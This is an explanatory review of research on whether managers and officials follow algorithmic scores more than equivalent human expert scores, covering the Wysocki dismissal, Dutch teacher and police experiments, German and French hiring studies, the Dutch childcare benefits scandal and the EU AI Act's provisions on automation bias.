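# Are algorithmic scores followed more than expert scores when other evidence about an employee conflicts with them?

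## The question and what a fair test of it needs

Employers and public agencies often judge people on both a numeric score and a written assessment by somebody who has watched them work. Algorithms now produce many of these scores. When a low score conflicts with a good assessment, the manager or official in charge has to decide which to follow. Psychologists and scholars of public administration have asked whether managers and officials then give more weight to an algorithm's score than to the same score from a human expert. Writers on the subject often cite the case of Sarah Wysocki, a teacher whom the public schools of Washington, D.C., dismissed in July 2011.

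Wysocki was finishing her second year at MacFarland Middle School. In May 2011 her assistant principal praised her "motivated students" and "positive learning environment" in a written evaluation and urged her to share her methods with colleagues. Classroom observers had given her 3.2 out of 4. She lost her job because of a low "value-added" score, a statistical estimate of how much a teacher has contributed to pupils' test results. Turque (2012) explained the calculation in *‘Creative ... motivating’ and fired*, a *Washington Post* article. For each of Wysocki's pupils, a research firm found others in the city with the same test score the previous year. It used their later results, adjusted for pupils' backgrounds, to predict how her class should do. The class averaged 54.2 out of 99 in reading against a prediction of 59, and fell more than six points short in mathematics.

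A formula determined much of what followed. The District of Columbia Public Schools (DCPS) rulebook for that school year, *IMPACT Group1 Guidebook* (2010), lists four component scores, each between 1.0 and 4.0. A teacher's own value-added score counted for 50 percent, classroom observations for 35, commitment to the school community for 10, and the school's value-added score for 5. Multiplying each score by its weight and adding the results gives a total between 100 and 400. A total from 175 up to just under 250 meant "minimally effective", and two such years in a row made a teacher "subject to separation from the school system". Wysocki had already been rated minimally effective in her first year.

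A teacher with the lowest possible value-added score, 1.0, gets 50 points from it and needs a perfect 4.0 on everything else to reach 250, the minimum for keeping her job out of danger. With Wysocki's observation score of 3.2, she could not score above 222, however much her colleagues valued her. For teachers at the bottom of the value-added scale, the district had therefore settled most conflicts between that score and the observers' judgments before it evaluated any particular teacher.

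People still had ways to disagree. Kate Walsh, president of the National Council on Teacher Quality, replied to the *Post* that a principal could request a waiver of a dismissal, and presumed that Wysocki's principal had not. Wysocki also appealed. Fourteen of her 25 pupils had come from a school where the test's publisher had found an unusually high number of wrong answers erased and corrected, so their starting scores may have been too high. Education Week (2012) explained that a teacher who inherits inflated scores will struggle to show growth. According to Turque, the appeal panel answered that investigating cheating was outside its responsibilities and that the value-added score therefore remained valid.

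The panel may have deferred to an algorithm, or it may only have applied its terms of reference and would have upheld a low score from a team of human inspectors just as firmly. One case cannot show which explanation is right. In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) try to distinguish them with three experiments in the Netherlands modelled on Wysocki's case. They say the district ignored her record, which slightly overstates it, since the formula counted her record but other inputs outweighed it. In their experiments, a person makes the decision instead of a formula.

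### Terms, and one small school

Suppose a school board has three teachers on trial contracts and can keep two. Teacher A scored 4 out of 10, B scored 6 and C scored 8. Each score comes with a short *written evaluation*. A's is warm, B's is poor and C's is mixed. *Incongruence* is the degree to which the scores and evaluations rank the teachers differently. It is high here because the teacher with the lowest score has the best evaluation, and it would be lower if A had the mixed evaluation instead.

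*Adherence* means making the decision that the score supports. In the example, a board adheres if it lets A go rather than letting B go because of her write-up. An *equivalent expert score* has the same value, scale and stated accuracy as the algorithm's score, but the board is told that it comes from human experts. A's score would still be 4, but it would be attributed to consultants. The *source effect* is the difference in adherence between boards that believe an algorithm produced the 4 and boards that believe consultants did. The Dutch experiments use a very similar task, in which a score like A's 4 is a fictitious prediction of a teacher's future performance on a scale from 1 to 10. This is called the *ILE score*, after the Dutch for "Innovative Teachers' Evaluation".

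Researchers often report a source effect as an *odds ratio*. The odds of an outcome are the number of times it happens divided by the number of times it does not. If 20 of 100 boards let A go after reading that an algorithm scored her, the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. If 10 of 100 do so after reading that consultants scored her, the odds are 10 to 90, or about 0.11. The odds ratio is the first figure divided by the second, or 2.25. A ratio of 1 means no difference, and a ratio below 1 means boards followed the algorithm less than the consultants. The odds ratio is easy to misread as the ratio of the percentages, which here is 2. The same odds ratio can also correspond to gaps of different sizes. A ratio of 1.5 can mean a rise from 10 to about 14 percent, or from 30 to about 39 percent.

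### What different lines of research predict

*Automation bias* is undue deference to an automated aid despite contradicting information, or a failure to look for such information. A board shows it if it lets A go because of the algorithm's 4 without properly reading her write-up. Psychologists documented the tendency in aviation and healthcare, where people have long worked with automated aids. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc take two reasons for it from that research: people regard automated systems as inherently superior, and they prefer to avoid the mental effort of finding and weighing other evidence. The Dutch experiments measure the bias as higher adherence to an algorithm than to an equivalent expert. If the bias carries over to personnel decisions, the odds ratio should be above 1.

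*Algorithm appreciation* means giving an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. A board member who thought well of A shows appreciation by revising that opinion more after a 4 from an algorithm than after a 4 from the consultants. The proposed explanation is that people expect algorithms to predict better. Appreciation should also produce an odds ratio above 1, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc treat the two tendencies as similar. They are worth keeping apart, though, because giving an algorithm extra weight is sensible where it does predict better, and because an experiment can find appreciation without showing people any evidence against the advice.

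*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, to give an algorithm's advice less weight than equal or worse human advice. For example, a board might keep A despite the algorithm's score of 4 but would have let her go if the consultants had given her the same score. The usual explanation is that people lose confidence in an algorithm more quickly than in a person after seeing it make a mistake. If so, a board using a scoring system for the first time has little reason for aversion, unless its members have heard about algorithms failing elsewhere.

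The remaining prediction depends on who is being judged. *Selective adherence* means following advice more often when it fits a stereotype or prior belief about the person. For example, a board might override the 4 when A belongs to the ethnic majority but accept it when she belongs to a minority with a bad reputation. The idea comes from research on motivated reasoning, which finds that decision-makers give more weight to information that suits their beliefs and dispute information that does not.

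Alon-Barkat and Busuioc expect selective adherence to human advice as well, so that argument alone predicts no source effect. They also hypothesize that algorithms make selective adherence worse. People may feel less responsible when a machine seems to be in charge, and they can use a score that looks neutral to justify a prejudice they already hold. If so, the source effect should be larger for a teacher from the stereotyped group than for her colleagues, and an average over all teachers could hide that difference.

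### Two requirements

To tell these predictions apart, an experimenter has to compare the algorithm's score with an equivalent expert score. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc object that a comparison with no score cannot separate the effect of an algorithm from the effect of any number. Suppose that 5 of 100 boards let A go when they see only the write-ups, and 20 of 100 do so when they also see an algorithm's 4. The score led 15 more boards to let A go, but a 4 from anyone might have had much of that effect, since a number is compact and makes three teachers easy to rank. If 20 of 100 boards also let A go when the 4 comes from the consultants, the algorithm as such added nothing. If only 10 do, then 5 of the 15 extra decisions are due to having a number and 10 to its source.

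The stated accuracy of the two scores must also match. If a board reads that the algorithm is right 95 percent of the time but reads nothing about the consultants' record, it has a good reason to follow the algorithm more. The experimenter can remove that reason by stating the same accuracy for both scores, but people may still have their own ideas about which source to believe.

A fair test also needs evidence that contradicts the score. If A had both the lowest score and the worst write-up, nearly every board would let her go, but that wouldn't show deference to the score, because the boards would have made the same decision from the write-ups alone. A board has to disregard the write-up to follow the score only when the write-up favours A. In earlier experiments on automation bias, participants likewise worked with automated aids that disagreed with other indicators. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc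 preserve this conflict by never pairing the lowest score with the worst write-up.

Together, these conditions also let the experimenter test for "undue" deference without knowing what the right decision was, which in personnel matters usually nobody knows. A, for example, may really be the weakest of the three. If the evidence is held constant and only the label changes, any extra adherence must come from the label.

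This design measures something narrower than the definition of automation bias suggests. If boards rely far too much on both kinds of score, and to the same degree, the source effect is zero. A task that presents all the evidence in one table also cannot identify people who would never have looked for it, which is the other half of the definition.

The earlier studies of algorithmic advice in public-sector decisions met neither requirement. They concerned pretrial decisions in American criminal courts, where a judge may see an algorithm's estimate of the risk that a defendant will reoffend. This summary of them follows Alon-Barkat and Busuioc. Stevenson (2018) used Kentucky court records to compare detention before and after a 2011 reform that made risk assessment mandatory. Releases rose at first, but the increase almost disappeared within a few years. Judges were also more likely to override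 a low score for a black defendant than a similar score for a white one. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi (2019) had lay participants predict reoffending with and without an algorithm's assessment. The assessment did not significantly change their decisions, even when they received feedback on its high accuracy or had an incentive to be right. In two 2019 papers by Green and Chen, lay participants followed the algorithm more when it rated a black defendant as high risk or a white defendant as low risk.

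That looks more like selective adherence than automatic deference. But it is weak evidence about whether the source of advice matters, because each study compared the algorithm's advice with no advice. Participants might have used the same risk figures just as unevenly if the figures had been attributed to an experienced probation officer. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also point out that the studies included no other evidence that conflicted with the score. A participant who agreed with the algorithm may have reached the same conclusion from the case itself, and the fact that the advice did not sway participants in the experiment by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues is also weak evidence against automation bias.

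### Human oversight and the AI Act

European Union law already treats over-reliance on AI as a risk. The AI Act relies on people to catch the errors of "high-risk" AI systems. The current wording of Article 14, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that these people be able to disregard, override or reverse a system's output. They must also be able to remain aware of a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output, which the Article calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, observe that the Act mentions no other psychological bias. To their knowledge, no earlier provision of EU law had named a cognitive bias.

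*Recital 57* of the Act lists systems for evaluating workers and for decisions on promotion and termination among those that should count as high-risk. One example on the European Commission's *Employment* page is a tutoring platform that computes a performance score for each tutor and closes the accounts of tutors whose scores stay low. Washington's value-added score would be a similar case if the statistical model behind it met the Act's definition of an AI system. In both cases, a rule turns the score into a dismissal. A warning about over-reliance is no use there, because no person decides how much to rely on the score.

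None of this binds employers or their suppliers yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed the requirements for high-risk employment systems, including Article 14, to 2 December 2027. For systems intended for public authorities and already in use by that date, the deadline is 2 August 2030. One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline updated in October 2026, only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had been published by then, and the rest were still in development.

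The gap matters because Laux and Ruschemeier want those standards to refer to current research on automation bias. They doubt that the duty will work well as it stands. It falls on the provider who builds the system, but the bias arises in the organisation that uses the system. The duty will also be hard to enforce, because proving that an overseer was biased would often require knowing what the unbiased decision would have been.

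What a standard should require depends on which prediction is right. If people defer to a score because a machine produced it, a warning about machines addresses the cause. If they defer equally to any score, the warning is too narrow, and a manager who has learned to distrust the algorithm will still accept the consultants' 4. If people already discount algorithms, the warning could lead them to reject good advice. Article 14's definition of automation bias covers any over-reliance on a system's output, without comparing it to reliance on human advice. A manager who relies too heavily on algorithmic and expert scores alike would therefore show no source effect in an experiment but would still have automation bias in the Act's sense.

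## The Dutch teacher experiments, and the effect of ethnic background

Ordinary citizens took part in two of the three Dutch experiments, and civil servants in the third. In the second experiment with citizens (Study 2), Alon-Barkat and Busuioc tested for selective adherence. Participants read short written evaluations of three teachers beside ILE scores from an algorithm or from human experts, then chose which teacher should lose a contract. The teacher with the lowest score had a Dutch surname for some participants and a Moroccan-Dutch surname for others. Moroccan-Dutch people are a negatively stereotyped minority in the Netherlands, so if adherence is selective, participants should accept the low score more readily when the teacher has a Moroccan-Dutch surname.

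### The surname in Study 2

Among the 792 participants in this comparison, 8.6 percent let the lowest-scored teacher go when the surname was Dutch and 12.3 percent when it was Moroccan-Dutch, an odds ratio of 1.50.

The Moroccan-Dutch surname raised the teacher's odds of losing the job by 50 percent, but it raised the probability by 43 percent. With that surname, the teacher lost the job in about four more decisions out of every hundred.

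Even this difference is uncertain, because the 95 percent confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.95 to 2.40, which includes slightly lower odds of adherence as well as more than double the odds. The p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the surname made no real difference, is .042 in a one-sided test, which counts only gaps in the predicted direction. Counting gaps in either direction, as a two-sided test does, raises it to .083, above the customary threshold of .05. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had a theory that predicted the direction, so the one-sided test is defensible, but its result is only just below the threshold. If the two groups were about equal in size, the percentages correspond to roughly 34 and 49 people. If one of those 49 had chosen differently, the one-sided p-value would probably have been above .05 too.

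The gap also has more than one possible explanation. The Moroccan-Dutch surname belonged to the teacher with the lowest score, so dismissing that teacher also meant following the score. Some participants may have believed the low score more because it fitted a stereotype, which is selective adherence. Others may have wanted to dismiss that teacher whatever the score was, which is ordinary discrimination. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the Moroccan-Dutch surname to a teacher with a high score and checking whether dismissals of that teacher also rise.

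The results for each source are evidence against the hypothesis that algorithms make selective adherence worse, because nearly all of the ethnicity gap arose among participants who believed the score came from experts. In that group, adherence was 6.2 percent for the Dutch surname and 12.9 percent for the Moroccan-Dutch one. Among participants who believed the score came from an algorithm, the figures were 10.6 and 11.6 percent.

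That difference between the sources could easily be due to chance. A test of whether the ethnicity gap depends on the source gives p = .147. Each of the four groups had about 200 participants and between 12 and 26 dismissals, so only a very large difference would have been statistically significant. Study 2 therefore does not establish that human experts bring out more prejudice than algorithms do, nor does it support the fear that algorithms bring out more.

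The same four percentages can also be compared between the algorithm and the experts. When the teacher had a Dutch surname, participants followed the algorithm more often than the experts (10.6 against 6.2 percent). That difference, about 21 dismissals against 12, is well within the range of chance, so it is not good evidence of automation bias. When the teacher was Moroccan-Dutch, participants followed the experts slightly more often.

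### Civil servants in February 2021

Because the theory is about officials rather than ordinary citizens, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc gave the same kind of choice to 1,345 Dutch civil servants in February 2021 (Study 3). The civil servants followed the algorithm's scores less often than the experts', the opposite of automation bias. They let the lowest-scored teacher go in 4.8 percent of cases when the score came from an algorithm and in 8.6 percent when it came from experts (odds ratio 0.54, confidence interval 0.34 to 0.83).

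The civil servants followed the experts about as often as the citizens in Study 2 had, but they followed the algorithm less than half as often. They followed the experts in 8.6 percent of cases and the algorithm in 4.8 percent. The citizens' rates, averaged over both surnames, were about 9.5 percent for the experts and about 11 percent for the algorithm.

These numbers are small in absolute terms. Someone choosing at random among three teachers would drop the lowest-scored one a third of the time, but fewer than one in ten civil servants did, whichever source they read about. All of Study 3's findings on sources and surnames therefore depend on the roughly 90 people who dropped that teacher.

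The ethnicity effect reversed as well. Adherence was 8.3 percent for a Dutch surname and 5.0 percent for a Moroccan-Dutch one, an odds ratio of about 0.58. If the two surnames went to groups of equal size, a gap this wide would arise by chance around 2 percent of the time in a two-sided test, so the evidence for the reversal is somewhat stronger than the evidence for the original effect. The evidence that the two studies differ is stronger still, because on the same rough assumption a swing in the odds ratio from 1.50 to 0.58 would arise by chance less than 1 percent of the time. Pooling the studies would give a ratio near 0.9, which would not describe either group of participants.

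Alon-Barkat and Busuioc had also changed parts of the procedure since Study 2, and the civil servants who took part were not a balanced cross-section of the Dutch public service. This does little harm within Study 3, because participants were randomly assigned to read about an algorithm or about experts, so both groups are skewed in the same way. But the skewed sample limits how far the 0.54 applies to civil servants in general, and it weakens any comparison with the citizens.

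Familiarity with the use of algorithms in government may help explain why the civil servants followed the algorithm less often than the experts. Among the 498 who were unfamiliar with it, adherence was 6.9 percent for the algorithm and 8.8 percent for the experts, a gap that is not significant. If half of each group read about each source, the overall percentages imply adherence of about 3.6 percent for the algorithm and 8.5 percent for the experts among the other 847. Civil servants who were familiar with such algorithms seem to have trusted the algorithm less than those who were not, but to have trusted the experts about as much.

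The data do not establish that the source effect exists only among civil servants who know about government algorithms. A subgroup of 498 with about 40 dismissals would often fail to show an effect even if it had one as large as everyone else's, and the difference between the two subgroups is not significant on these figures. Familiarity was also not randomly assigned, so civil servants who know about algorithms may differ from their colleagues in age, education or the kind of office they work in.

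### The childcare benefits scandal

Study 3 took place weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over a scandal that involved both an algorithm and ethnic discrimination. Between 2004 and 2019 the tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. It stopped parents' childcare benefits and ordered them to repay everything they had ever received, sometimes because of tiny mistakes. Marriages broke up and people lost their homes. Social workers removed more than 1,600 children from affected families, according to DutchNews' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024).

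The tax authorities selected the suspects partly with an algorithm, a "risk classification model" that scored benefit applications by their risk of inaccuracy, according to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021). Amnesty's press release *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) states that racial profiling was part of the model's design and that the false accusations fell disproportionately on ethnic minorities. The Dutch privacy regulator had concluded in July 2020 that the tax office's use of data on second nationalities was unlawful and discriminatory. The office should have removed these data in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020).

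The timing of Study 3 matters because civil servants who took the survey in February 2021 and saw an algorithm's low score next to a Moroccan-Dutch name had just seen the government resign over something similar. A parliamentary committee delivered its report, *Unprecedented injustice* (Dutch House of Representatives, 2020), on 17 December 2020. Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021 (DW, *Dutch government resigns over child benefits scandal*, 2021), and a further, full-scale inquiry was reported on 11 February (DutchNews, *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal*, 2021).

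### Why the civil servants may have answered differently

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc favour the scandal as the explanation, suggesting that it made civil servants more alert to discrimination and to the failures of algorithms. This would explain both reversals, since the scandal gave people reason to distrust an algorithm's score and to be careful with a minority teacher. It also fits the finding that trust in the experts held steady while trust in the algorithm dropped, and that the drop was larger among people who knew about algorithms in government.

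The scandal fits these results less well than it seems to, though. The accusation of ethnic profiling was public before Study 2. *Tax office accused of racial profiling in daycare fraud investigations* (DutchNews, 2019) shows that members of parliament were already demanding answers in May 2019, yet the citizens in Study 2 leaned against the Moroccan-Dutch teacher. Much of what the public now knows about the algorithm also came out too late to influence the participants in Study 3, since Amnesty published its analysis eight months afterwards, in October 2021. And 37 percent of the civil servants were unfamiliar with government algorithms in the month when the scandal should have been hardest to miss. Many of them may have thought of it as a story about harsh officials and bad laws. The Venice Commission (2021), which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, called the shortcomings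 systemic and found that they involved all branches of government. Civil servants who saw the scandal that way had no special reason to blame the algorithm in particular.

Social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression, might also explain the result. A civil servant might have spared the Moroccan-Dutch teacher in a survey but acted differently on a real school board. The reversal of the ethnicity gap gives this explanation some support. If the civil servants had been free of prejudice, the gap should have been near zero. It would reverse if some of them were correcting for a bias they suspected in the score or in themselves. They may have done this to impress the researchers or because they sincerely wanted to be fair, and a survey with no consequences cannot distinguish the two.

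Social desirability explains the source effect less easily. Each participant read about only one source, so nobody could look enlightened by trusting the experts more than the algorithm. Participants could still have felt that deferring to a computer looks bad. Social desirability is also compatible with the scandal as an explanation, because the scandal may have worked by making it more embarrassing to seem prejudiced or credulous.

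The remaining possibility is that civil servants differ from citizens regardless of the scandal. They apply rules of equal treatment in their work, they may have to justify their decisions to a superior or a court, and some have used government software and seen it go wrong. They might therefore have discounted the algorithm's scores and protected the minority teacher in 2018, as they did in 2021.

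Studies 2 and 3 cannot distinguish between these explanations, because both the population and the date differed between the studies. The table shows the odds ratios from both. A surname ratio above 1 means more adherence when the lowest-scored teacher was Moroccan-Dutch, and a source ratio above 1 means more adherence to the algorithm than to the experts.

| | Before July 2020 | February 2021 |
|---|---|---|
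| Citizens | Surname 1.50, source about 1.2 (Study 2) | No data |
| Civil servants | No data | Surname about 0.58, source 0.54 (Study 3) |

The civil servants' ratios may reflect the scandal, their occupation or the altered procedure. Estimating how much the scandal and occupation each contributed would require data from citizens in February 2021 and from civil servants before July 2020, but there are none for either group.

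It is too late to survey civil servants before the scandal, and researchers have had little chance to wait for it to fade. The tax office received a record fine over a blacklist of 270,000 people, according to AP's *Record fine for Dutch tax office over personal data list* (2022), and a second parliamentary inquiry reported in 2024. In May 2026 a state commission on discrimination was still urging the government to stop profiling citizens with large-scale data analysis, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026). But an experimenter could run the same task with citizens and civil servants in the same month. If the two groups gave similar results, it would be hard to argue that civil servants are a special case. Running the task in a country without such a scandal would help show whether the scandal affected the results.

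### Dutch police officers and an AI's advice

A later experiment with Dutch officials gives some idea of how general the distrust was. Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Just like I thought*, surveyed 124 police officers in May and June 2021, a few months after Study 3. The officers read about a burglary, an ATM robbery and a stabbing, and had to help close off the area. For each crime, a mock AI system, based on one that the Dutch police were developing, recommended one of two locations. The researchers knew from interviews with officers which location would seem right to a professional. For instance, ATM robbers usually escape by motorway in fast cars, so only the location near the motorway fitted the officers' judgment. The researchers randomized which location the system recommended and whether it gave a reason.

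Officers trusted the recommendation more when it agreed with their professional judgment. When the system gave no explanation, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 was 5.26 for recommendations that agreed and 4.73 for those that did not. When it gave an explanation, the averages were 5.25 and 4.98. Agreement had a significant overall effect on trust (p = .003), but explanations did not. Selten and colleagues conclude that officers are prone to confirmation bias and only trust AI recommendations that confirm what they already thought.

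"Only" is too strong for these numbers. Even the recommendations that went against the officers' judgment scored well above 4, the midpoint of the scale. The effect on behaviour also looks modest. Each extra point of trust went with about 27 percent higher odds of choosing the recommended location, so a drop in trust of about 0.4 points would lower those odds by about 9 percent. The two groups with the widest gap in trust also differed in the same direction in their general trust in technology. The researchers think that difference was too small to matter and that the recommendations themselves may have produced it, which is possible.

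The officers may not have been biased. An experienced officer has a decent reason to doubt an AI that sends a patrol away from the motorway after an ATM robbery. Selective adherence in the teacher experiments is more troubling because a surname carries no information about how somebody teaches.

The police experiment included no human adviser, so it cannot show a source effect, and officers may well have shown the same pattern of trust in a colleague's tip. But their average trust of about 5 out of 7 is evidence against the broadest version of the scandal explanation, in which Dutch officials came to distrust all government algorithms. The officers were judging escape routes, however, and a prediction about where a car will go may seem more acceptable than a score that decides whether a person keeps a job.

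### Michael and Mehmet

In *Michael is better than Mehmet*, Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach (2024) studied selective adherence to a biased hiring algorithm. They asked 260 German-speaking participants, most with no experience in human resources, to help select applicants for two jobs, a manager and a software developer. For each job, participants saw eight short profiles, each with a photo, a name and a score from 0 to 100 that supposedly came from an algorithm and that they could change. For half of the participants, the scores reflected only qualifications, while for the other half, Turkish applicants scored 10 points lower than equally qualified Germans.

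Participants who saw the biased scores partly corrected them. They changed the scores by 11.8 on the study's measure, compared with 9.5 for participants who saw fair scores. The average corrections to the matched pairs imply that, relative to the group with fair scores, they removed about four of the ten points separating Turkish applicants from their matched German applicants, so more than half of the penalty remained. Only 41 percent of the participants who saw the biased scores said they had noticed a bias in favour of Germans, compared with 12 percent of those who saw the fair scores.

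Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach tested for selective adherence by checking whether people with worse attitudes toward Turks left the scores alone more often. They correlated three measures of attitude with how much participants corrected the scores in each of the two jobs. One of the six correlations was significant. Participants who reported warmer feelings toward Turkish people made more changes in the manager round (r = −0.156, p = .012; the minus sign presumably comes from a scale that runs from "very often" to "never"). With six independent tests, at least one will be significant by chance about a quarter of the time, and .012 would not pass a standard correction for multiple tests.

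A more basic weakness of the correlation is that, judging by its p-value, it includes all 260 participants, half of whom saw fair scores and so had no discriminatory advice to follow or resist. The measure also adds up changes to all eight applicants in either direction, so someone who raised a German's score counts as having relied less on the algorithm, just like someone who corrected the penalty for a Turkish applicant. A better test would include only the people who saw the biased scores and measure how much of the ten-point penalty each of them reversed.

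The other link to attitudes is a bit stronger. Participants with more negative feelings toward Turkish people were less likely to report a bias (p = .003). But this result also comes from the full sample, including the 130 people who had no bias to notice, and negative feelings explained only about 5 percent of the variation. The experiment shows convincingly that many people miss a biased score and only partly correct it, but the evidence that prejudice determines who does so is weak. No group received the same scores from a human recruiter, so it is also unclear whether the algorithm affected how participants responded.

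### Having to answer for the decision

Busuioc and Alon-Barkat designed a follow-up that bears on what distinguishes officials from citizens. Their conference abstract, *Can accountability moderate decision-makers’ biased processing of AI algorithmic advice?*, describes a repeat of their earlier experiment in which some participants are randomly assigned to "pre-decisional accountability". This normally means that people learn before they decide that they will have to justify the decision. Research in social psychology suggests that this expectation makes people weigh evidence more carefully, and Busuioc and Alon-Barkat hypothesize that it will reduce selective adherence.

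The abstract describes the design but gives no results. A positive result would make the occupational explanation of Study 3 more credible, since civil servants are used to justifying their decisions, unlike most citizens on an imaginary school board. It would also be more useful to an employer than any finding about the scandal, because an organisation can require managers to justify a dismissal but cannot control whether a scandal brings down a government.

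## Hiring experiments that compare algorithms with human recommenders

*Should I Trust the Artificial Intelligence to Recruit?* (Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux, 2022) reports the best-known evidence that people follow an algorithm more than a human expert. The participants were French recruiters, who had no reason to be thinking about the Dutch benefits scandal. Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux had predicted that the recruiters would follow the expert more.

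The 694 participants came from an online panel, and about half had been selecting staff for at least three years. Each read an advertisement for an HR manager and two short, fictitious résumés. One candidate fitted the advertisement exactly, while the other had weaker experience, education, and language and managerial skills.

A control group chose between the candidates without advice. The other participants saw a recommendation from either the head of a recruitment agency or an algorithm called HR Predict. The recommendation favored the suitable candidate for some participants and the unsuitable one for others. Participants chose the candidate they thought was better, rated both on a 10-point scale, and rated their trust in the recommendation on a 9-point scale.

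Participants trusted the expert more than the algorithm, by 0.44 points (p < .001). Their trust was only 0.1 to 0.2 points lower when the recommendation was wrong, a difference that could be due to chance, so many of them probably did not notice the mistake.

Their choices were the opposite. After a wrong recommendation from the algorithm, 55.4 percent ranked the unsuitable candidate first, compared with 40 percent after a wrong recommendation from the expert (odds ratio 1.86, p = .01) and 35.8 percent in the control group. The ratings followed the same pattern. Without advice, participants rated the suitable candidate about half a point higher than the unsuitable one. This lead shrank to 0.3 points after a wrong expert recommendation. After a wrong algorithmic recommendation, they rated the unsuitable candidate 0.2 points higher.

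These recruiters did not follow the algorithm more than the expert when the recommendation was right, as people who defer to machines should. The published percentages and group sizes imply that about 68 percent chose the suitable candidate after a right recommendation from the algorithm, compared with about 74 percent after a right one from the expert. The odds ratio for the algorithm is therefore about 0.76, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 0.45 to 1.28, so the true ratio could well be 1 but is unlikely to be near 1.86.

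Across right and wrong recommendations, participants followed the algorithm about 62 percent of the time and the expert about 57 percent. The odds ratio is about 1.2 and is not significant. It was almost the same among the Dutch citizens in Study 2.

The wrong recommendations are still the better test, because the résumés contradicted the advice only when it was wrong. Recruiters followed this wrong advice more when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human recommender. But the results for correct recommendations make it harder to attribute this difference to a general trust in algorithms.

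Lacroux and Martin-Lacroux call the behaviour typical of automation bias but do not conclude that the bias caused the bad choices, because more than a third of the control group made the same choice unaided. They also suggest that participants may have thought the algorithm or the expert had noticed something in the résumés that they themselves had missed. That is a sensible reason to follow advice when unsure which candidate is better.

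Experience with such software seems to have made recruiters warier. Those who had used it at work trusted the algorithm's recommendation about 0.27 points less than those who had not. Similarly, Dutch civil servants who knew about government algorithms showed lower adherence. General recruitment experience may have had the opposite effect, since experienced recruiters were somewhat more likely to follow the algorithm when it was wrong (p = .053). That result is exploratory, and the analysis appears to include all 287 people who saw an algorithmic recommendation, although only about half of them saw a wrong one. In the whole sample, 5 percent used such systems regularly and 63 percent had never used one. The experiment predates ChatGPT, so recruiters today may react differently.

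### Why the French and Dutch results might differ

In the Dutch experiments, the evidence against the advice came from written evaluations that already included a judgement of each teacher, whereas French recruiters had to compare degrees, jobs and languages to work out which candidate was stronger. The French task is harder, so advice of any kind could have more influence on the choice. This difficulty would explain why the algorithm had more influence than the expert only if recruiters thought that algorithms were especially good at matching résumés to job descriptions.

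The French recruiters were also much less sure of the answer. More than a third of the control group chose the unsuitable candidate, while only about one in ten Dutch citizens let the lowest-scored teacher go. When so few people follow a score from any source, there is less room for the source to make a difference. But this probably does not explain the whole difference between the studies. If the French odds ratio of 1.86 had applied in Study 2, adherence to the algorithm would have been about 16 percent instead of about 11. With roughly 400 people reading about each source, the experiment would probably have detected an effect that large.

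A bigger problem is that the French experiment varied more than the source of the recommendation. The expert's recommendation came as excerpts from telephone conversations, while the algorithm ranked the candidates by how closely they matched the job description and gave a matching rate for each. The 1.86 could therefore reflect a preference for numbers over conversation excerpts, and the recruiters might have been just as impressed by a matching rate from the agency head.

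The format could also explain why the expert did better in both conditions. If the excerpts included reasons, recruiters had much more to check against the résumés than a matching rate would give them. Good reasons would have made the right recommendation more convincing, and bad reasons would have helped recruiters spot the wrong one.

Participants also learned different things about the two sources' track records. The agency head had helped the company with earlier recruitments, whereas HR Predict came from a startup that used the latest AI techniques. The sources' accuracy was not matched, as it was in the Dutch experiments, so some recruiters may have assumed that the algorithm was more accurate.

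Finally, dismissing a teacher is more unpleasant than turning down an applicant. Fangbin Lin, Mandy Cheng and Kerry Humphreys studied this kind of reluctance in an experiment where 242 experienced managers appraised a hypothetical employee and could use or ignore an algorithm's rating. According to UNSW Business School's *What's behind the hidden manager bias risk in AI performance reviews?*, about 60 percent used the rating when it was high, but only about 42 percent did when it was low. Managers who avoided the low rating tended to worry about damaging their relationship with the employee.

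Letting managers change the weights the algorithm gave to different kinds of customer feedback raised use of the low rating to 63 percent, apparently because they felt they understood the calculation better. Letting them adjust the final rating did not have this effect.

The Dutch participants may have felt a similar reluctance to act on a low score. That would help explain why so few of them followed either source, but not why the citizens treated the two sources alike. The appraisal experiment cannot show why, because none of its managers received a rating from a human.

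### The same advice under two labels

Cecil, Lermer and colleagues (2024) kept the format constant in *Explainability does not mitigate the negative impact of incorrect AI advice*. Participants played recruiters looking for a head of quality management at an automotive company. They had up to 45 seconds to judge each of 16 two-page résumés as suitable or unsuitable against a list of criteria. Half of the candidates met the criteria, so every decision had a right answer.

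One group received no advice. The other groups received advice on every résumé, and three-quarters of it was correct. Some participants read that the advice came from Julia Schmid, a recruiter who had recently joined the company, and others read that it came from AI-Hire, software the company had recently introduced. The researchers ran the experiment with 370 students and then repeated it with 242 human resources employees.

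The HR employees showed no significant source effect (odds ratio 1.14, p = .427). Among students the odds ratio was 1.35 (p = .031), but the effect was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for attitudes to AI, work experience and similar characteristics.

These ratios are based on correct decisions, not adherence to advice. The students decided correctly more often with human advice, which Cecil and colleagues interpret as a slight tendency toward algorithm aversion. But their statistical model estimates the effect of the advice's source separately for right and wrong advice, and the 1.35 applies to wrong advice. Deciding correctly after wrong advice means rejecting it, so the students rejected Schmid's wrong advice more often than AI-Hire's. By the model's estimates, they followed about 38 percent of her mistakes and 45 percent of the software's.

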